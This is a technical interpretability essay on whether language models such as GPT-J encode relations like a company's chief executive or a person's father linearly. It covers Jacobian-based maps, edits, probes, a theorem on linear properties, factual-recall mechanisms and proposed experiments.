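All four relations have good affine maps, even though the network is clearly nonlinear between their subjects. So the usual label "linear" for such relations means only that an affine map reproduces most of the answers.

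Layer normalisation explains part of the understatement. A simple example is a function that only rescales vectors to length 1, with two subjects at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Going from the first to the second changes the output by (−1, 1). Changing a vector's length doesn't change the output, so the Jacobian at (1, 0) keeps only the second coordinate of a change, and the Jacobian at (0, 1) keeps only the first. Their average halves both coordinates and predicts a change of (−½, ½), which has the right direction but half the size. With eight subjects at right angles to one another, the average shrinks changes by only an eighth, so the actual change is 8/7, or 1.14, times the predicted one. Normalisation of this simple kind therefore can't account for ratios of 2.5 to 4.3.

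Saturation could produce ratios that large. Suppose the output is tanh(1.5x), an S-shaped curve that levels off at both ends, and the two subjects are at x = −1 and x = 1. The slope at both points is 0.27, which predicts a change of 0.54 between them. The real change is 1.81, about 3.3 times as much, because the steep part of the curve lies between the subjects. A network might behave like this if it already assigns high probability to its answer at each subject, so that small changes to the state have little effect but a large one switches the answer. Multiplying the slope by about 3.3 makes the linear map match the curve at both subjects, even though the curve is far from straight.

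A single slope factor is enough only if W underestimates all changes by about the same factor. For sports, the ratio varies a good deal between pairs, and the map still works fairly well. Hernandez and colleagues report no ratios for relations whose maps fail, such as chief executives. A large but consistent ratio there would mean that W gets the direction right and the size wrong, which is easy to correct. If the predicted change were often near zero or backwards, W would have the wrong direction, and no slope factor would help.

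### What a successful edit shows

Edits through the inverted map also provide evidence, because they use the matrix without the anchor or slope factor. The table compares these edits with faithfulness in GPT-J.

| Relation | Faithfulness | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|
| Task done by tool | 0.29 | 76% |
| Company's chief executive | 0.06 | 31% |
| Star's constellation | 0.41 | 27% |

The case that the model computes a tool's task nonlinearly is weak. There are 51 possible tasks, so edits in arbitrary directions would rarely produce the chosen task. As noted earlier, the matrix is probably sound, and a poor anchor or near-ties between tasks may explain the map's wrong answers.

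Even 31% is far above chance for chief executives, because the edit has to produce one particular name out of more than 200. The matrix has evidently captured something about companies that affects which name the model gives. The answer must also depend at least partly on the state the map starts from.

But this doesn't show that the state contains the chief executive's name in linear form. If an edit makes GPT-J name Microsoft's chief executive when asked for Apple's, it may have replaced the part of Apple's state that represents its chief executive. Or it may have made Apple's state so similar to Microsoft's that the later layers look up Microsoft's chief executive. The two are especially hard to tell apart when each answer belongs to only one subject.

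One could distinguish the two possibilities by also asking the edited model where the company's headquarters are. If that answer also changes to Redmond, the edit has changed the company and not just one fact about it. Ravfogel and colleagues ran this kind of test on small transformers they had trained. They measured how often an edit changed the intended answer (A) and how often the subject's other answers stayed the same (C), and combined the two as √(A·C). This score was high whenever the network had enough dimensions to store its facts. For GPT-J, Hernandez and colleagues checked that the model still produced fluent text after an edit, which doesn't distinguish between the two possibilities.

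A failed edit is also ambiguous, because the matrix may point in the wrong direction or the network may get the answer from somewhere the edit doesn't reach. Replacing the whole state with another subject's helps to tell these apart, because it gives a ceiling for how often edits can succeed. If a full replacement changed the model's answer for the chief executive in only 35% of cases, an edit that succeeded in 31% would be nearly as good as any edit of that one state could be.

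For constellations, the map reproduces more answers than the edits can change. Many star names contain an abbreviation of the constellation, such as "Cnc" for Cancer in "rho01 Cnc". An affine map could learn to extract this abbreviation from the star's state, while the network could also get it from other tokens or earlier layers that the edit does not change. That would explain the reversed gap, though nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

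### A definition that doesn't depend on the method

Whether a good map exists is a separate question from whether a particular method finds it. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, give a formal definition that concerns only existence. They write f(x) for the model's final state after a text x, and g(y) for the vector that the decoder head holds for token y. The probability of y as the next token is proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)). Let s be a text such as the subject's name, q a text that asks for the relation, and sq the two joined together. The model represents the relation linearly if there are a matrix A and a vector a such that, for every text s,

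P f(sq) = P(A f(s) + a)

P is a projection that keeps only the directions relevant to the answers under study, such as those that distinguish one language from another.

They then prove that, under certain conditions, this property holds either in all models that give the same next-token probabilities or in none of them. The reason is easiest to see when the states and the token vectors make use of every available dimension. Earlier work had shown that two such models of equal size can assign the same probabilities only if their states are related by an invertible matrix M, so that f′(x) = M f(x). If the first model represents the relation linearly, then (leaving out P)

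f′(sq) = M f(sq) = M(A f(s) + a) = (MAM⁻¹) f′(s) + Ma

which is an affine map for the second model.

Marconato and colleagues extend the result to models of different sizes and to models with unused dimensions. In these cases, the parts of a state that don't affect the next-token probabilities can differ in any way between two models, so the theorem requires the linear map to rely only on the parts that do affect them.

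In the simple case, one can state the definition without mentioning hidden states. When the token vectors span the whole space, the log odds of the possible next tokens determine f(s) by a linear formula. So a relation is linear exactly when the log odds between its answers, after the question, are a constant plus a weighted sum of the log odds between tokens that could directly follow the subject. The weights must be the same for all subjects. For fathers, one fixed formula would have to give the odds of "Moshe" over "John" from the model's next-token probabilities after "Yehudi Menuhin" in ordinary text. The idea is similar to the salience explanation of Rohweder and colleagues.

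The theorem doesn't settle the question for GPT-J. It concerns the final state, whereas the maps for GPT-J start from early or middle layers, which can hold information that never influences the next word after the name. It also requires the models to give identical probabilities for every text. GPT-J and OLMo-3-7B don't, so their shared failures on parents and chief executives aren't an instance of "none". Finally, the equation must hold exactly for every text, and even the map for capitals would fail that test.

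### A linear probe that works where the Jacobian map fails

The trained classifier from *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* puts this definition to the test. It has to predict the probabilities that Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-2-2B gives to the possible answers to a question about a sentence, using only the hidden state for the sentence without the question. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart:

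KL = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / p̂(y)]

Here p(y) is the model's probability for answer y and p̂(y) the classifier's.

The study used 80% of the sentences for training and the rest for testing. The table shows how well the classifier's top answer agreed with the model's at a middle layer, as an F1 score, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Question about the sentence | Sentences | Possible answers | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
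|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which language? | 9,542 | 20 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| Past, present or future? | about 10,000 | 3 | above 0.90 | above 0.90 |
| Opinion or fact? | 8,090 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| True or false? | 9,123 | 2 | above 0.90 | above 0.90 |

Matching the full probabilities is harder than matching the top answer. For tense, the KL divergence in the final layer was about 0.02 for Llama but 0.23 for Gemma. Gemma's result for opinions means little, because the model gave almost the same probabilities for every sentence.

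Language and tense were already easy to predict from the state in the early layers, while truthfulness and opinion were easiest to predict from the middle layers. Rephrasing the question had mixed effects. Asking about the language in Italian instead of English lowered Llama's scores by about 7 points. Gemma's scores fell by 12.5 points on average with Italian and Spanish but changed little with Chinese. Llama's results for truthfulness were the same whether the answers were "True" and "False", "Valid" and "Invalid" or "Yes" and "No", but Gemma's varied considerably, especially in early layers.

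The Jacobian map came close to the classifier only on truthfulness. In two other cases it matched the model's answers but seldom the correct ones, because of a strong bias towards a few tokens, such as "Arabic" and "Swahili" when Gemma had to name the language.

The result for tense therefore shows that a failed Jacobian map does not necessarily mean that the model computes the answer nonlinearly, although the two methods needed different prompts.

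Like any trained probe, though, the classifier could have learned to solve the task itself, for example by working out the tense from verb forms represented in the state. In a control that shuffled the states among the sentences, the classifier did much worse on language, tense and truthfulness, so it wasn't just learning which answers are common. But this control doesn't show that the model uses the same linear function as the classifier.

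With at most 20 possible answers, these tests also say little about relations that lead to unique names.

### A nonlinear network with a linear relation

The construction by Ravfogel and colleagues, in which each subject's vector has one block per relation, shows that the word "nonlinear" can refer to two different things. Each block encodes an answer as a list of +1s and −1s. A small perceptron receives the whole stack along with the number j of the relation in the question. For block number ℓ, it computes a penalty

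f = 2|j − ℓ|

which is 0 for the block it needs and at least 2 for all others. It then replaces each entry v in the block with

[v − f]₊ − [−v − f]₊

where [x]₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. With a penalty of 0, this returns v unchanged. With a penalty of 2 or more, both terms are 0, because v is only ever +1 or −1. Adding up the blocks leaves only the answer to the question.

This network needs its nonlinear step to select a block. But for any fixed relation the selection is linear, so the Jacobian at any subject would be exactly the matrix that extracts block j, and the map would be perfect without a slope factor. Nonlinear selection between stored attributes therefore can't explain why a map fails, and for a map to fail, the answer has to depend nonlinearly on the subject.

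The same study includes networks in which a failed map does mean that the model computes the answer nonlinearly. The team trained small transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects, with up to 16 relations. In one version, where training could adjust the subjects' vectors, the networks learned every fact with 128 dimensions, and a linear map fitted on some subjects predicted the answers for others almost perfectly.

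In the other version, the subjects' vectors stayed at their random starting values. These networks also learned every fact, though they needed 512 dimensions for 16 relations. The linear map did no better than chance. A random vector identifies the subject but contains no information about its answers, so the network has to look them up in its weights. No decoder, linear or not, could find the answer for a new subject from such a vector.

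A second experiment confirmed the difference. The team froze each trained network, invented new facts and calculated subject vectors that should encode them. Networks with learned vectors answered many questions about the new facts without further training, while networks with random vectors stayed near chance.

Real language models may do both. Rohweder and colleagues suggest that enrichment works as a lookup and that later layers select from the enriched state. If so, a relation would have a good map when the lookup happens before the layer where the map starts, and a poor one when it happens later or at another token.

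Limited space in the hidden state could be one reason a model leaves some facts in its weights. The construction needs 6R log₂N + 1 dimensions for R relations and N subjects, which is 1,153 for 16 relations and 4,096 subjects. The trained networks worked with 128 dimensions. If the number they need also grew in proportion to R log₂N, GPT-J's 4,096 dimensions would hold a few hundred relations for a million subjects. A model that can answer questions about more relations than that might keep the most common attributes in the subject's state and look up the rest. This is speculative, because real facts aren't random and hidden states also hold much other information.

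Ravfogel and colleagues' probes on real language models, mentioned earlier, were affine maps trained on 80% of the subjects and tested on the rest. Their target was the decoder head's vector for the answer's first token. At the best layer, the probes ranked the right token first for 58% to 66% of facts about people and 47% to 59% of facts about companies, depending on the model. A separate check on three models included only facts for which the right token was among the model's own top three. In that check, the probes ranked the right token first for 53% to 55% of facts. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 14% to 18%.

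These maps don't cover the worst failures. The team had a language model compile the data and asked it for each person's father and mother, but neither relation is in the final set. The final set does include company founders, architects and film directors, but the paper reports their results only as part of category averages.

### What a nonlinear decoder could settle

The most informative control would be a small nonlinear network trained to predict the object from the same hidden state and tested on subjects left out of its training. Testing on new subjects would show whether the state contains the answer in a form that can be decoded by a general rule. Finding some nonlinear function from the state to the answer isn't enough, because GPT-J's remaining layers already compute one for every father it names correctly, unless they take the answer from other tokens.

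The table shows what to expect in four cases. The last column refers to replacing the subject's whole state with that of another subject.

| Source of the answer | Well-fitted linear map | Nonlinear decoder | Effect of replacing the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the state, in linear form | works | works | answer changes |
| In the state, in nonlinear form | fails | works | answer changes |
| Looked up later from the subject's identity | fails | fails | answer changes |
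| Other tokens or earlier layers | fails | fails | answer stays the same |

The conclusion of Hernandez and colleagues is consistent with both a nonlinear code and a later lookup, which are very different mechanisms. If groups of companies each had their own linear map, the decoder could learn which map to use and the result would look like a nonlinear code, whereas a separate map for every company would look like a lookup.

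Hernandez and colleagues, Ravfogel and colleagues, and *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* all use linear decoders on real language models. The bilinear probe that Kim and colleagues used on invented families is closer to this control, but it receives the states of both relatives and only has to recognise a match.

Even when tested on new subjects, a decoder could do well without reading the father's name from the state. Some people in the dataset are siblings, so the decoder might have seen their father in training. A son may have his father's first name. A person's nationality and period also make some first names much more likely than others, which helps the decoder because only the first token counts.

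Shuffling the answers is the usual check on whether a decoder learns the task by itself. Shuffling all fathers would be too easy a comparison, since no decoder could then predict them for new people. A better check would shuffle fathers only among people of the same nationality and period. A decoder trained on these pairs could still learn which names are common in each group, so if one trained on the real pairs did better, it would have to be using information about the individual. Another check is to test the decoder on the nearly 800 people whose father GPT-J gets wrong. If it does as well on them as on the 206 whose father GPT-J names correctly, it is probably guessing from the same clues in both cases.

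The shortage of known facts makes a decoder hard to train. An ordinary classifier won't work because almost every father has only one child in the data, so the right answers for the test subjects rarely appear in training. The decoder would instead have to produce a vector to compare with the vectors for names, as the affine maps of Ravfogel and colleagues do. Learning this from 206 examples may be impossible even if the information is there. LLaMA-13B, which correctly names about 676 of the fathers, would be a better choice. If the decoder still failed, one could train it on an equally small sample from a relation with a good map to see whether a lack of data was to blame.

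## Is the answer retrieved over several layers and token positions?

An LRE starts from the subject's hidden state at one token and one layer. GPT-J, by contrast, can attend to every token of the prompt in each of its 28 layers when it names a company's chief executive. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that for relations involving very many names, the model may rely on an encoding that spans several layers.

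### Three steps from the subject to the answer

The standard account of factual recall comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied GPT-2 and GPT-J on about 1,200 questions each, all of which the model answers correctly, and found three steps:

1. **Enrichment.** Perceptrons in the early layers add attributes to the hidden state at the last token of the subject.
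2. **Passing on the relation.** Attention copies information about the relation to the last position of the prompt, where the model predicts the next token.
3. **Extraction.** In the upper layers, attention heads at the last position read the enriched subject and pick out the requested attribute.

To test the first step, they decoded the subject's state into its top 50 tokens and measured what share appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Switching off the early MLP layers in GPT-2 lowered it by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for switching off attention.

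The other two steps were tested by blocking the last position's attention to certain tokens over several neighbouring layers. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words cut it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers.

They also decoded what each attention layer adds to the last position. In GPT-2, the answer was the top decoded token for at least one layer on 68% of questions. The table shows how this share changes when the last position can attend to fewer tokens.

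| Tokens the last position can read | Questions for which attention extracts the answer |
|---|---|
| All | 68% |
| All except the subject's last token | 38% |
| All except the whole subject | 30% |
| Only the subject's last token and the last position itself | 44% |

The subject's last token matters most, but other tokens matter too. When the prompt's last position can attend only to that token and itself, it extracts the answer much less often than it normally does. Some of this drop may be a side effect of blocking the other tokens, because a head's attention weights must still add up to one over the tokens that remain.

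The model also tends to extract the answer at more than one layer. The answer was the top token for an average of about two attention layers per question, and for a perceptron layer at the last position in 31% of questions.

### What later studies add

Recent work supports the order of the steps but finds more variation in where they happen. *Beyond Importance* (2026) replaces one component's output with its output on another prompt and scores how much this affects the prediction. For the perceptrons in the first layer, the score falls from 0.214 to 0.081 if the two prompts share a relation, but only to 0.172 if they share a subject, so these perceptrons seem to process mainly the relation. For a late attention layer, sharing a subject lowers the score from 0.067 to 0.014, while sharing a relation hardly changes it, which is consistent with the layer retrieving facts about the subject.

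Where a model stores facts seems to depend on its family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) finds that early perceptrons play a key role in GPT-type models, whereas Qwen-type models store factual associations more in attention.

In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) describe other studies that found that several mechanisms, at the subject, the relation's words and the last position, each contribute to the answer. In their own experiment, they trained linear probes on attention head outputs to tell 16 relations apart. The probes were less precise for relations with many possible objects and for relations where the probes drew on more heads.

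The probes only identify the relation and don't decode the object, so this is weaker support than it looks for the idea that large ranges go with spread-out retrieval. In Llama-3.1-8B, they identified the constellation relation with an F1 score of 99%, although its linear map is mediocre in both GPT-J and OLMo-3-7B. The number of heads is also a property of the trained probe, not necessarily of the model.

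*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studies questions whose answer depends on a date and finds two routes by which the date affects the answer. In the first, the date changes the subject's hidden state, and the relation determines which attention heads read that state. In the second, MLPs in the upper layers turn the date directly into a preference for the object that fits the year. The usual prompts for LREs contain no date, but the second route shows that the network can partly bypass the subject's state when selecting an object.

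### What a map from one state misses

Suppose the output state for a subject x is

o(x) = A s(x) + u(x)

Here s(x) is the hidden state the map starts from, and A is what the later layers do with it, which we assume is linear. The term u(x) is everything that reaches the output another way, including what attention copied from the subject in earlier layers and what it copies from other tokens.

Changing s(x) doesn't change u(x), so the Jacobian is A. With β = 1, the map's constant is

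b = mean of [o(xᵢ) − A s(xᵢ)] = mean of u(xᵢ)

The map therefore returns A s(x) plus the average of u over the eight reference subjects, and its error is the difference between u(x) and that average. The error is zero if u is the same for every subject. But if part of the father's name reaches the output other than through s(x), the map replaces that part with an average over the fathers of the eight reference subjects.

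A trained regression can do better than the Jacobian when attention has already copied information from the subject's state. The regression can use that information if it is still in the state, while the Jacobian reflects only what later layers will still use from it.

Retrieval can also happen too late for the map. Suppose a perceptron after the map's layer stores a company's chief executive in a single neuron, which adds

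v · [k · s − t]₊

to the company's state. The vector v stands for the name, k for the company and t for a threshold, and the bracket is zero unless the state matches k closely. At the eight reference companies the neuron is off, so its slope is zero and the averaged Jacobian contains no trace of v. The map can't return a name that it could only have got from this neuron. Real perceptrons share neurons between many subjects, so a map would usually capture some of what they add.

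Storage in attention heads doesn't in itself cause the same problem. Once its attention weights are fixed, a head multiplies every subject's state by the same matrix. Geva and colleagues estimate that for 39% of the answers that attention extracts in GPT-J, some head's matrix links the subject to the answer. The Jacobian includes that matrix, so it can capture such links even for subjects outside the eight examples. Adding up the contributions of many heads doesn't make a map fail either, because a sum of linear maps is linear.

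### Why maps collapse in late layers

Starting the map from a later layer doesn't always help when the model looks up the answer after the map's layer, because it can make the map less faithful. For the sport an athlete plays, Hernandez and colleagues find that the map works when it starts anywhere from about layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J, but its faithfulness drops steeply after that. They suggest that the athlete's hidden state then discards the stored attributes to make room for predicting the next word.

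To test this, they removed the relation's words from the prompt, leaving only names and sports, so that "basketball" came directly after "LeBron James". Faithfulness then kept rising in the late layers. This fits their explanation, since the next word is now the sport itself.

But both results also follow from how a transformer works. When other words stand between the subject and the object, the subject's state can affect the output only through attention in later layers. After the last layer no attention remains, so A is exactly zero and the map gives the same answer for every subject. When the object comes directly after the subject, the subject's last token is also the last position. Its state after the final layer is the output state, so the map at that layer is perfect by definition.

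The collapse starts around layer 17, possibly because GPT-J has finished reading the athlete's sport by then, even if the state still contains it. In Geva and colleagues' examples, the top tokens for Joe Montana at layer 22 of GPT-J still include "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". This is only one athlete, but it suggests that the sport isn't erased. A regression trained on late layers could settle this, because it would still work if the state contained the sport but the model no longer read it.

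Rohweder and colleagues tried six layers between 5 and 23 in OLMo-3-7B. Layer 17 was best for 15 of the 28 relations, about three times as many as expected if the best layer were random. The other 13 were spread over the remaining five layers. Many attributes thus seem to be available around the same depth, after enrichment and before the last position has finished reading them.

For the relation between companies and their chief executives, faithfulness stays low at every layer of GPT-J. This rules out a simple late lookup, in which the name is added at the company's token and stays there for several layers before attention reads it, but it doesn't rule out retrieval in pieces. Suppose perceptrons add four parts of the answer in layers 6, 10, 14 and 18, and attention copies each part in the next layer. At any layer, at least three parts have either been copied already or not been added yet,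 so a Jacobian map never captures more than one.

### Leakage when an edit replaces one state

The same two routes explain why edits stop working at earlier layers than maps do. Later tokens may already have copied information about the original subject from layers before the edit, which Hernandez and colleagues call leakage. Inserting another subject's real hidden state fails at similar layers, so the inverted map isn't the cause.

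A small calculation shows how this separates the two scores. Suppose GPT-J favours "trumpet" over "guitar" by m points for Miles Davis, and "guitar" over "trumpet" by m points for Cat Stevens. A share p of each preference still has to pass through the subject's state, and the rest has reached the output by other routes. After we insert Cat Stevens's state, the lead of "trumpet" is

(1 − p)m − pm = (1 − 2p)m

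so the edit succeeds only if p is more than one half. The map for Miles Davis adds his remaining preference, pm, to the average of the other routes. If the reference subjects are evenly split between the two instruments, that average favours neither, and the map gives the right answer for any p above zero. As p falls from layer to layer, edits therefore fail first. In practice, the average usually favours some answers, so the map fails before p reaches zero.

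Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, avoid much of the leakage by making the same edit to the subject's last token at every layer. Their edits still work best when derived from early layers, while their accuracy at reading an attribute from the state rises up to layer 19 of Llama2-7b. Leakage between the layers of one token is therefore not the only reason that editing and reading work best with different layers. The subject's other tokens are not edited and may still leak.

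### Reading the object before the final layer

Hernandez and colleagues always end the map at the final layer. Chanin and colleagues, who wanted to find directions for concepts such as "located in France", ended it earlier. In Llama2-7b, they computed the Jacobian from the subject's state at layer 17 to the object's state at layer 21 of 32, averaged over all the object's tokens. Then they inverted the map to get one direction in the subject's state for each object. They assigned each subject to the object whose direction had the largest dot product with the subject's state.

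| Method | Accuracy, Llama2-7b | Accuracy, GPT-J | Successful edits, Llama2-7b | Successful edits, GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier object layer, all object tokens | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Final layer, first token only | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Trained linear classifier | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.76 |

The first two rows differ in both the layer and the number of tokens. In a separate sweep over layers 18 to 31, earlier layers gave better accuracy even for objects with a single token, so the layer matters by itself. The gain in accuracy was larger for objects with several tokens, but earlier layers hardly improved edits.

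Only attention can move information from the subject's token to the object's, so a Jacobian from layer 17 to layer 21 reflects only what attention heads copy in those four layers. This is evidently enough to find good directions for many relations. Stopping at layer 21 also leaves out the nonlinear steps of the last ten layers, which may have more to do with the exact next token than with the concept.

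We don't know whether an earlier end point would help with unique names. The study leaves out one-to-one relations because every object needs one subject for training and another for testing. It could include a father only if the dataset listed at least two of his children. The directions also only have to tell a relation's objects apart, not produce the object's name from the whole vocabulary, so these accuracies aren't comparable with faithfulness.

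### Is the name ever at the subject's position?

A possible alternative to retrieval in pieces is that the company's token never contains the chief executive's name and only passes the company's identity to the last position. Perceptrons there would then look up the name. This is close to the salience explanation of Rohweder and colleagues.

The entity lens typically ranks the chief executive about 32,000th, which fits the rival explanation but doesn't prove it. The lens reads only layer 17, so it would miss a name that appears only in later layers. A model can also extract an answer that ranks low. Geva and colleagues found that in GPT-2 the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's state when attention extracted it, though they used a simpler lens.

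Three experiments could separate the two explanations.

**A joint map.** Instead of one state, the map would use the states of the subject's tokens at all layers:

o ≈ b + Σ Aₘₜ sₘₜ

Here sₘₜ is the state of token t after layer m, and Aₘₜ is the averaged Jacobian for that state's direct effect on later tokens in the next layer. The map uses the states the network actually produced, so it includes anything the perceptrons retrieved. It needs no training, which matters because GPT-J names so few of the fathers correctly. Names differ in length, so a first version might use only the first and last token of each name. The map has to leave out the last position, because its state eventually contains the answer whichever explanation is right.

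Geva and colleagues ran a similar test by giving later attention layers the subject's states from an early layer, as if enrichment had stopped there. In GPT-2, this reduced the extraction rate by up to half. Repeating the experiment separately for chief executives and capitals would show whether both relations need late enrichment. The states can't come from too early a layer, because the model needs a few layers to combine the parts of a name.

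One could stop all later tokens from attending to the subject from layer ℓ onwards, and find the earliest ℓ at which the model still answers correctly. By that layer, the later positions have received all the information they need from the subject. Decoding the last position at that layer would show whether it already encodes the answer or whether later layers still have to retrieve it.

| Where the name is produced | Joint map | Subject frozen after a few layers | Last position once it no longer needs the subject |
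|---|---|---|---|
| At the subject's last token, in pieces over several layers | works | answer lost | already contains the name |
| Partly at other tokens of the subject | works if it includes those tokens | answer lost if all tokens are frozen | already contains the name |
| At the last position, by perceptrons | fails | answer survives | name appears only in later layers |

Real models may mix these cases, so interpreting the results would require comparing them with results for a relation that has a good map, such as capitals. The table also assumes that each piece is roughly linear once it is in the subject's state. If the joint map failed but freezing destroyed the answer, the likely reason would be a nonlinear code at the subject.

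Lucky guesses could distort the results of all three experiments. According to Chanin and colleagues, GPT-J names Clint Eastwood as the father of almost any invented person called Eastwood, so it can produce this answer from the surname alone. To filter out such guesses, one could replace each person's first name and keep only the people for whom the model's answer changes.
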